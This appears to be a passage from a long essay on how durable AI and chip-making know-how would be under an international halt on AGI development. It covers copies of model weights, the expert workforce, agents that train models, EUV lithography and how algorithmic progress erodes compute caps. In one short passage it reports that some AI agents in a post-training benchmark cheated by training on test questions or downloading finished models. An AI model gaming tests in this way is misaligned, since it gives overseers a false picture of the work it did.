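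*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Nobody can tell how many separate copies that represents, because one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times. Downloads are highly concentrated in a small share of models, according to Hugging Face (2026). Popular models must exist on many private machines, but an obscure one may have only a handful of copies.

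### How long the copies last

Digital storage decays faster than good paper. Hard disks wear out, and flash drives gradually lose their contents if left unpowered. Dead links can also make surviving files unusable. Many training programs download other software when they start, and some large image collections are mainly lists of links to pictures on other people's websites.

Many copies make up for this if they fail independently. Suppose each copy of a file has a 90 per cent chance of disappearing during a long halt. The chance that ten copies all disappear is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For a hundred copies it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The real odds of survival would be better, because owners who still cared about a file could move it to a new disk.

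But the copies are not fully independent, because Hugging Face has been the main platform for open models since 2019. A bankruptcy or a government order could remove millions of its public files at once. The popular weights would survive on private machines, but training logs, cleaned datasets and half-trained models might not, because few people download them. Someone rebuilding deep learning could learn more from those files than from another set of finished weights.

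A few archives aim to last much longer. In 2020 GitHub put a snapshot of its active public code on film and stored it in a former coal mine on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The film should last for centuries and includes early versions of the standard tools, but it predates nearly all the code behind today's large language models. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive based in France, keeps a growing collection of public code, but stores it on ordinary computers that somebody has to maintain.

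### How many people have the skill

The best-documented estimate of the number of skilled people comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research it proposes to restrict.

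They started with the contributors that companies list for their models. OpenAI named 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. Three Chinese companies named 544 between them. That makes 2,708, and some leading companies publish no such list, so the researchers rounded the total up to about 5,000. They also give figures for narrower and wider groups:

| Group | Approximate number |
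|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust with the computing budget for a leading model | under 150 |
| People critical to the most advanced models | hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions |

These are rough figures from 2025, and the field has grown since. Contributor lists can include people who did small or routine jobs, and they leave out able people at universities and smaller companies. A low number also suits MIRI's proposal, which relies on governments keeping track of researchers. Still, unless the estimates are wrong by a large factor, the experts are a small group within a very large field.

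The smallest group of AI experts is not much bigger than the group of experienced American bomb designers, so the judgement needed to run the largest AI projects could be nearly as easy to lose as the designers' judgement. But thousands of colleagues already work beside the AI experts and see many of their decisions.

A researcher who was 30 when a halt began could still explain at 60 which approaches had worked. But their practical fluency would have gone long before, along with much of the software it depended on. A halt would have to last two generations, the period MacKenzie and Spinardi considered for nuclear weapons, before rebuilders had no experienced researchers left to consult.

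### What companies publish and what they keep

The published core includes everything needed to understand how a modern language model works. It has three main parts besides neural networks and gradient descent, which is the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights.

The first is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets the program draw on all the earlier text when it predicts the next fragment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A rebuilder who knew about the transformer would not need to repeat the search that led to it.

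The second is scaling, the discovery that a model's error falls in a regular way as developers use more computation. A simple version of the rule is

error = floor + a ÷ (computation)ᵇ

where the floor is the error that no amount of computation removes, and researchers estimate *a* and *b* from small training runs. If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation removes about 11 per cent of the error above the floor. The rule tells a developer roughly how good a large model will be before anyone pays for it. The numbers apply only to a particular method and dataset, so rebuilders would have to estimate them again, but they could do that cheaply.

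The third is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use this after the main training run, in a stage called post-training, which turns a program that continues text into a useful assistant.

Companies are much less open about how they prepare data, how they keep huge training runs going, and what they tried without success. Publishing the weights does not fill these gaps because, as the Open Source Initiative points out, weights alone do not include the training data and code. In June 2026, *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still described training language models as highly human-intensive. Someone has to plan each round of experiments, build suitable data, keep jobs stable, test the intermediate versions and remember what has already happened, often over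 many hours.

A company's record of failed experiments may be of limited use to someone rebuilding the field. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a set of experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI, found that a negative result applied only to the exact method used at the time. Some changes that did nothing at first became useful after other parts of the method changed. Anyone restarting the field with different chips and software would therefore have to repeat many of the failed experiments to check whether the results still held.

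The lack of theory is a more serious problem. In 2021, Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* reported AI researcher Ali Rahimi's view that deep learning rests more on a collection of tricks than on systematic analysis. Fogbank showed that a recipe nobody fully understands can be lost when its makers leave. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, replied to Rahimi that many sciences go through such a phase. Engineers built steam engines, for instance, long before anyone worked out the laws of thermodynamics. If theorists kept working during a halt, they might explain why the tricks work, which would make the know-how easier to preserve and adapt.

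### Rebuilding an old model from public instructions

Outsiders' attempts to rebuild models from published material show how much of the skill is tacit. The cheapest example is nanochat, a project by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. Willison's October 2025 blog post, *nanochat*, describes it as a complete system for training and using a small chatbot, in about 8,000 lines of code. Four hours of training on eight rented chips cost about $100 and produced a model that could just about hold a conversation. Twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019.

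The project then got faster. By January 2026, it took 3.04 hours and about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts OpenAI's original cost at about $43,000 for a week on 32 chips, about 600 times as much. In March the developers cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a better-prepared dataset, which shows how much good data can matter and that some of it is now public. According to the software company Apidog, an AI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, later found changes that cut the time to 1.65 hours.

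OpenAI had never released GPT-2's training data, so the people who rebuilt the model had to find their own. They did not need OpenAI's unwritten skills, because Karpathy had put the necessary know-how into a program that other people could run, much as the PCR machine replaced a technician's skill.

But nanochat is a favourable case. Karpathy is an expert, thousands of others had worked on similar models in the meantime, and part of the saving comes from better chips. The rebuild also needs only eight chips in one machine, so it avoids most of the problems of training on thousands of chips.

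Other projects publish the records that companies usually keep private. For *open-sci-ref 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on eight different datasets and released all the intermediate weights, the logs and the training code. A newcomer can compare a new run with theirs at every stage and see where it starts to go wrong, which used to require an experienced colleague. However, their largest model has 1.7 billion weights, and some open models now have a trillion. The Olmo models from Ai2, an American non-profit laboratory, are larger, and AI World counts them among the few models that are credibly fully open.

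### How far open developers are behind

Rivals also rebuild models whose makers try to keep the method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which was much better at hard problems because it reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper on the method. The secret had lasted about four months, whereas outsiders took six years to match GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography.

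Several groups have measured how long open-weight models usually take to match closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index, and its *Open-weight models* collects results on particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute has measured the delay for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

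| What the tests measured | Delay in months | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | about 3 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 | British institute, in Semafor |
| Understanding furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
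| Public tests | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models* |

The private tests are probably the fairest, because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have already seen. Even so, the leading companies' secrets have given them a lead of less than a year.

Extra computing power does not explain how the open developers caught up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 still came within two points of GPT-5 on the general index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but the figure would have to be more than ten times too high for Kimi K2.5 to have used more computing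 power.

These delays occurred while the field was active, and a field that had stopped would recover more slowly. The open developers already had trained staff, working data centres and recent experience. Some can also train their models on answers collected from a rival's model, a technique called distillation, which would be impossible if the rival's model were switched off. So the delays are good evidence that little of the know-how is exclusive to one company, but they don't show how quickly people could recover it after a generation without practice.

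### Models that can train other models

An AI model can look at a failed training run and suggest what went wrong, which no book or other record left by an earlier technology could do. Developers train language models on papers, code and years of technical discussion, including a lot of advice that engineers posted in passing and never put in a manual. A model can apply this material to a new problem, write the code, run it and try again.

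Prime Intellect tested how much of this ability remains without internet access. It gave 18 models a program that trains a small language model and asked them to reach a fixed level of error in as few training steps as possible. The original program took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The models could use eight chips, in some cases for more than a week.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, needing 2,726 steps and closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, needed 2,930 steps and closed 52 per cent. An earlier version, Kimi K2.7, had closed only 7 per cent.

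Almost all of the models found the same useful ideas, which resembled ones in the published literature, and none invented a fundamentally new method, so they differed in how well they ran experiments. The weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or mistook a bug in their own code for a flaw in the idea. The stronger ones repeated tests that gave unclear results and returned to ideas they had rejected earlier. The weapons designers described by MacKenzie and Spinardi needed years of practice to acquire that kind of judgement. Anyone with a saved copy of Kimi K3 and the chips to run it can now use some of that judgement without the years of practice.

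Open-weight models are closer to the best closed ones in ordinary programming than in Prime Intellect's experiment. On a set of web-programming tasks that Ruby on Rails (2026) published in August, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and Kimi K3 in 57. The larger gap in Prime Intellect's experiment suggests that research judgement is harder to acquire than the ability to write code.

AI agents have also struggled with post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one chip to improve the scores of four small models, which had not been trained for conversation, on seven tests. The agents had internet access but no starter code. The best average score was 23.2 per cent, rising to 27.9 per cent in a later version of *PostTrainBench*, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions of these models that companies had post-trained and released.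 The best open-weight agents, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, scored 13.9 and 10.3 per cent respectively.

Those last scores are worse than they look, because the researchers got 18.1 per cent with no training at all, by putting a few worked examples in front of each question. But the companies had used thousands of chip-hours on their versions, and agents beat them at some narrow tasks. One agent brought Google's Gemma model to 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, whereas Google's own version scored 67. The agents' best score also rose from 9.9 to 23.2 per cent in about six months (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*). The open-weight models in this experiment are older than Kimi K3, so their results probably understate what the models people can now download are able to do.

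Agents do better when they can follow a published description. *ReproBAIT* (2026) gave coding agents the papers on three specialist AI tools for biology and asked them to rebuild the tools. Agents based on either closed or open-weight models could rebuild the two simpler tools, and Claude Opus 5 matched or exceeded their published performance. Results were much worse on the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well there, but only by looking up known answers instead of rebuilding the tool.

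The researchers worried that the agents might be reproducing public code from their training data instead of working from the paper. That would be a flaw in a test of reasoning, but it would hardly matter to someone trying to recover a lost method, because code reproduced from training data is as useful as code the model works out.

Agents have also begun to write the large programs that manage training. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes a system that starts with no code and builds a training program in stages. At each stage it does a real training run and compares the speed and results with those of an established program such as Megatron-LM. The comparison is essential because a mistake may show up only over a whole run. VibeTensor, an earlier AI-written system, was built without such a comparison and ran 1.7 to 6.2 times slower than the standard software. Someone rebuilding a training program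 would therefore benefit greatly from one old program that still worked. Without it, the new program might be slow or subtly wrong, though one that runs six times slower can still train a model.

All these experiments used far fewer chips than a leading company does, so they provide little evidence about the problems that arise when thousands of chips work together. A model also cannot repeat what nobody knew, such as Fogbank's need for an impurity, although a good model might have helped people discover that need.

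### Researchers who hand the work over

The same models could weaken the skills of the people who use them. Engineers learn to train models by doing it, especially by finding out why a run has failed. If an agent fixes the problem overnight, the engineer gets a working model but doesn't learn what caused the failure. Airlines have faced a similar problem since autopilots took over most of the flying, and American regulators have urged them to let pilots practise flying by hand.

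AI developers are already moving in this direction. PithTrain is designed for agents to work on. ForgeTrain's agents write software that no person has written before. Researchers at Hugging Face have given an agent the job of choosing a model's training sources and their proportions, one of the skills that companies guard most closely.

Henrich's model suggests this could matter even if nobody leaves the field, because N counts only people who practise the skill themselves. With β at 1 and α at 8 in his equation, a group of 5,000 gains about 1.1 units of skill per generation. If all but 500 of them delegate the work, the group loses about 1.2. The values are again only illustrative, and a generation of engineers is much shorter than a generation of islanders, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

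Delegating training to AI agents may also make bad work harder to notice. Some agents in Rank and colleagues' experiment trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training one. The researchers caught this because they expected cheating and had another model check for it. A team that had never trained a model by hand might accept such results and wrongly believe it had recovered the skill.

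However, agents leave better records than people do. Prime Intellect published its agents' working notes, code and results, and the reasoning of the open-weight models. A log of an agent's work may show why an idea seemed worth a second try, which human researchers seldom write down. Handing work to agents could therefore leave people less skilled while more of the know-how is written down. Companies can keep those files private, though, and people would still need practice to use them well.

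The loss is probably small for now. Yu and colleagues found that training still takes a lot of human work, and most senior researchers learned their trade before agents could do much of it. The danger would grow if a halt came after a decade of heavy delegation and also switched off the models. Engineers would then have to maintain or rebuild software that agents had written under their supervision. A halt that began today would leave more human skill behind, but any models still available to help would be less capable.

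Companies could easily switch off the models they keep only on their own servers, because each company holds relatively few copies of its closed weights and could delete them all. Nobody could be sure of deleting every copy of an open-weight model that strangers had been downloading for years. At one byte per weight, even a model with a trillion weights fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running a model that size takes several data-centre chips, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

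### What complete forgetting would require

People would completely forget deep learning only if they lost every usable copy of the papers and code, everyone who knew the methods, and every model that could explain them. Any one of these could help restore the others. A patient physicist could start experimenting with just a textbook. An engineer who remembered the transformer could write a basic version in a few hundred lines, and a surviving model could write that code and explain it to the engineer.

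Only a catastrophe could destroy all three together, and it would have to be worse than the collapse that MacAskill and Ord consider recoverable. A government that wanted the same result would have to silence the millions of people who know the basics and destroy every private copy.

The leading companies' private knowledge is much easier to lose. A halt could scatter their few hundred most experienced people in months, and a deletion order could erase the best closed weights and the private records in a day. Rebuilders would then start from roughly what outsiders could already do, which on present evidence is less than a year behind the leading companies. They would also have to recover whatever skill the outsiders had lost through lack of practice. Nobody can yet measure how much that would be, because the field has been growing since 2012 and has never had to restart.

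## Chip-making know-how

People can easily copy a trained model onto a disk, but they need chips to run it or train another. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the machines they use took decades to develop. Chip-making may therefore be the part of AI know-how that is easiest to lose.

### How an AI chip is made

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine uses light to transfer a pattern from a template onto the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface or add new material, and the fab repeats these steps to build up layers of transistors and wiring. It then cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. Labels such as "7 nm" and "4 nm" refer to generations of the process, and a lower number means finer patterns and more transistors in the same space.

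*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) describes the two kinds of lithography machine that matter most for AI. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines focus light through very pure water, and a fab can use them to make 7 nm chips by patterning the same chip layer several times. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns. They fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, then focus it with mirrors that take months to make. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Each costs about $250 million and contains more than 100,000 parts.

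An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. Both sit on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory, and a fault in assembly can waste all of them.

Large dies are hard to make because one defect can ruin a die. If defects are spread evenly, the yield, or share of usable dies, is roughly

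yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90 per cent of 1 cm² dies would work, but only 45 per cent of 8 cm² dies, which are close in size to Nvidia's largest. A fab that makes good phone chips may therefore still struggle with AI chips.

The skill is also concentrated geographically. Taiwan has more than 90 per cent of the world's capacity for advanced chips, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). Most of that capacity belongs to TSMC, which keeps 87 per cent of its 83,000 employees on the island. One of its executives says the company can get anything it needs there within an hour. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are leading suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

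### What is public and what is not

The basic approach to EUV is public, and researchers have published on it for decades. A newcomer can also learn from ASML's mistakes, such as first trying to make the light with xenon.

ASML keeps the details of its machines secret and limits which of its own staff can see them. Some of the know-how belongs to other companies. ASML's network includes 5,100 suppliers, and the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that works only with ASML. Chipmakers hold another part, because engineers have to run real wafers through a machine to find out what needs adjusting. A TSMC director described TSMC's and ASML's EUV engineers as "one team".

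Much chip-making know-how is tacit. In a 2021 survey of seven industry experts, "talent with technical know-how" ranked as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, became a significant international competitor after Liang Mong Song, a veteran of TSMC and Samsung, joined and brought other engineers with him.

### TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build a chip factory in Arizona. It owned the process, could buy the machines and had thousands of people who knew how to use them, so the project shows how long it takes to move chip-making know-how even when nobody has forgotten it.

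In July 2023 TSMC postponed mass production at its American factory from 2024 to 2025 (Gordon, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*, 2023). It could not find enough people in America who knew how to install equipment in a chip factory, so it brought in hundreds of workers from Taiwan. The American and Taiwanese staff had trouble adjusting to each other's way of working, and some Americans complained to Rest of World about the company's progress.

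In October 2024, a TSMC executive said the Arizona fab's early yield was about 4 percentage points higher than that of comparable plants in Taiwan (Fortune, 2024). Patel and colleagues point out that the comparison favors Arizona because TSMC had already spent more than two years refining the process in Taiwan, and the first Arizona chips were mostly small, at about 1 cm². Still, a yield this high suggests that TSMC can move a mature process overseas without losing much, as long as experienced people go with it.

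The company had found this harder in the 1990s. It started a joint venture called WaferTech in Washington State in 1996 and needed four years to get operations running normally. Even then, profit margins on identical products were 20 to 25 per cent lower than in Taiwan.

By late 2026 Arizona was a substantial chip producer. TSMC's fab there was supplying Apple alone with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). TSMC aims to start volume production of 3 nm chips at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027, and it broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

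But the site still depends on Taiwan. *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026) reports that some of the AI chips made in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins logic to memory. More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers came on three-year assignments that are now ending, according to a SemiWiki news report, and there are few local people to replace them. If they leave before training successors, the Arizona site will be a test of how well the know-how lasts without them.

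### China's lithography machines

China is trying to copy EUV technology without its owners' help. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and ASML has never sold one there.

A secret government project in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made working chips when the article was published. The project has used parts from old ASML machines and recruited former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while cameras film their desks, which should record some of the tacit knowledge for others to study.

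Anonymous sources close to the project told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, and their account fits the rest of the evidence. The Shenzhen team had both the hardware and people who had used it, whereas the Bulgarians who captured Greek fire projectors had only the hardware. The team's biggest remaining problem is the mirrors, which came from Zeiss rather than ASML's engineers.

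The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Low and colleagues expect large-scale commercial production between 2037 and 2039. They estimated that ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from a comparable prototype to commercial use, and added that to 2025. Both forecasts could be right, because making a few working chips is much easier than making millions.

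The second forecast relies on the history of a single company, ASML, and China's position is different. China knows which approach works, has generous state funding and can use AI to write software and plan experiments. But ASML worked with the world's best suppliers and chipmakers, and China's suppliers and chipmakers are less experienced.

News from late 2026 gives little reason to expect a sudden breakthrough. In October the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. It produced only 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspected such announcements were partly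 meant to attract funding and weaken support for export controls.

China has made more progress with the older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. But China makes only about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Low and colleagues had expected Chinese machines to reach large-scale 7 nm production in the mid-2030s. The July news makes an earlier date more plausible, but a factory still has to show that it can mass-produce 7 nm chips with the new machines.

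### China's AI chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, already makes them in large numbers without EUV. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million in 2026, and each is much more powerful. Huawei's 2026 output has the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's has that of 23 million.

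Even this overstates what China can make alone. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

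Memory chips are the tightest limit for now, although the public debate is mostly about lithography. A country rebuilding the industry would need every part of the supply chain, and a delay in any one part could hold up the rest.

### How long rebuilding might take

Scher and colleagues, the MIRI team, suggest that if governments decommissioned existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. This is a judgement, given without a calculation. They propose the milder step of keeping the chips under monitoring. Patel and colleagues say that restoring production of advanced logic chips from nothing would take decades, but they don't show how they reached that figure either.

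The cases give a rough check:

| Project | Start | Result | Years | Main advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Announced 2020 | Mass production, 2025 | about 5 | Working process, experienced staff, machines for sale |
| ASML's EUV machine | First working prototype, 2001 | First commercial chips, 2019 | 18 | World-leading suppliers and customers |
| China's EUV machine | Recruitment drive, 2019 | Commercial production, 2037–2039 (forecast) | 18–20 | Former ASML staff, second-hand parts, a known method |

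After a full decommissioning, a country could not buy machines as TSMC did. It might not find spare parts either, and other governments would probably try to stop it. A decade therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the time needed to make EUV chips again, though it could well be too short.

However, a country could train capable models without EUV. TSMC made 7 nm chips with DUV machines in 2018, and SMIC now makes Huawei's chips without EUV. Rebuilding DUV would still be slow. The Chinese company SMEE was founded in 2002 to make DUV machines, and the 90 nm model it prototyped in 2011 has hardly sold. But SMEE's record is a poor test of what a determined country could do, because Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML and had little reason to help SMEE improve its own. If ASML's machines no longer existed, chipmakers would have to accept inferior ones and learn to use them.

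The estimate also depends on how much governments shut down. The same Arizona fab makes phone chips for Apple and AI chips for Nvidia, so closing the whole supply chain would also end the production of new phones and computers. Patel and colleagues cite an American official's estimate that the 2021 chip shortage, which mainly affected older types of chip, cost the United States about $240 billion. Closing the whole supply chain would cost far more, and few governments would accept that loss for decades.

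If a ban covered only AI chips, a violator would not need a decade to make them, because it could take over a fab that was making phone chips and run AI designs on it. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer takes about five months to become a finished AI chip. Memory makers can also switch to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use. China's CXMT, which mostly makes ordinary memory, was expected to increase the wafers it starts for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. The violator would still have to set up packaging and improve its yields, so it might need a few years to produce AI chips in quantity.

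### Old chips and ordinary factories

Chips also keep working after the factories that made them close. If Nvidia's 2026 AI chips failed at a rate of a tenth of the remaining stock each year, about 12 per cent would be left after 20 years, equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, or three times Huawei's output for 2026. The failure rate is an assumption, and power supplies and network equipment would wear out too. But if a halt left the chips in place, its planners could not count on them all failing within a generation.

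Weak chips can train strong models given enough time. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do at most about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If 1,000 of them averaged 40 per cent of that, they could do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 in about five and a half months. In practice, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. Immature software was a large part of the problem, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are now beginning to train on Chinese chips.

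Better methods would make old chips more useful still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years of research would make up for a 27-fold shortage of computing power, which is about the size of Huawei's shortfall against Nvidia.

Most of the manufacturing skills would survive a ban on AI chips because other customers need them. EUV machines mainly made smartphone chips in their first years, and this was enough to keep ASML and its suppliers in business. Carmakers and camera companies still buy chips made with older processes. The skills that depend most on demand for AI chips are probably stacking high-bandwidth memory and packaging very large chips, so these would fade first.

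The rest would fade only if the whole chip industry shrank, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan or a long economic collapse. Fabs might then start to lose experience, as the wartime shipyards did when production slowed. EUV would be especially vulnerable because one company makes the machines and only a handful of companies buy them. DUV would probably last longer, since far more factories use it and a country could keep it going to make chips for its own cars and phones.

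## How long a halt on AGI development could last

The length of a halt depends on three processes that run at different speeds. If research continues, better methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. If research stops, the people who could restart it gradually lose their skill. Enforcement also tends to weaken as governments change, partners fall out and cheats learn what inspectors look for. Slowing one process can start another. A ban on research, for example, stops methods from improving but also stops researchers from practising.

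### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that sets out what a halt would involve. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead it, and each could veto changes. People could keep using existing AI models, and researchers could keep developing specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis.

The draft limits the total computation in a training run:

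- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so it would have broken this limit.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need permission. American and Chinese inspectors must be on site, and they check that the code uses only methods from an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Governments cannot stop people from running weights that are already public, but making large changes to those models would still take many chips.

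Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The draft also restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, let people train large models outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but countries could not fund, publish or teach the rest. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations.

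Scher and colleagues say restrictions on research are normally a bad idea, but they think a halt would fail without them. Their main reason is an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs and about new kinds of AI that might need far less computing power than deep learning.

### How quickly better methods could undo a halt

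The effect of threefold progress is easiest to see with the largest group of chips that could escape monitoring, which is 16 H100s. Each H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for AI training. If the 16 chips average half that speed, they do about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year.

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Without better training methods, the 16 chips would need 400 years to train a model of that size. But if better methods cut the required computation threefold each year, it would be 400 times smaller after about 5.5 years (3^5.5 ≈ 400), and the owner could then train the model in a year.

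This calculation assumes that the owner trains for one year in 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the model would become feasible about eight months sooner. Newer chips would not raise the draft's limit, which is on computing power and not the number of chips, but they would make a hidden cluster cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year.

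The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is based on today's largest models, and nobody knows how much computation AGI would take. If it took 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, the wait would be about 9.6 years.

Legal training runs would become a problem sooner than hidden ones. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is one-hundredth of 10²⁶, and threefold annual progress would close that gap in 4.2 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and that they could no longer control AI through chips if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Smaller limits would add little time; halving the permitted cluster from 16 chips to eight, for example, would add less than eight months.

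A ban on research also does little good if inspectors miss large clusters. Ten thousand hidden H100s could train today's largest models in about eight months without any progress in methods. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after about 1.7 years of such progress, 1,000 could do it in a one-year run.

### Whether threefold is the right figure

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress in more than one way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes looking for models that match earlier ones with less computation, and also holding the computation fixed to see how much more capable models become. Published estimates vary widely, and the example is sensitive to them:

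| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the figure | Years until 16 chips could train a 10²⁶ model in one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Methods stand still | Never |
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8.6 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 5.5 |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | High end in *The Closing Window* | 1.5 |

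The agreement between some of these sources is weaker evidence than it seems. The MIRI draft and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* both take the threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on a study from 2024. *The Closing Window* cites later work too, and its range starts at threefold, so threefold looks like a cautious figure for a period of unrestricted research. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on less than a tenth of the estimated computation, which also suggests the figure is cautious, though this is a single case and the estimate is rough.

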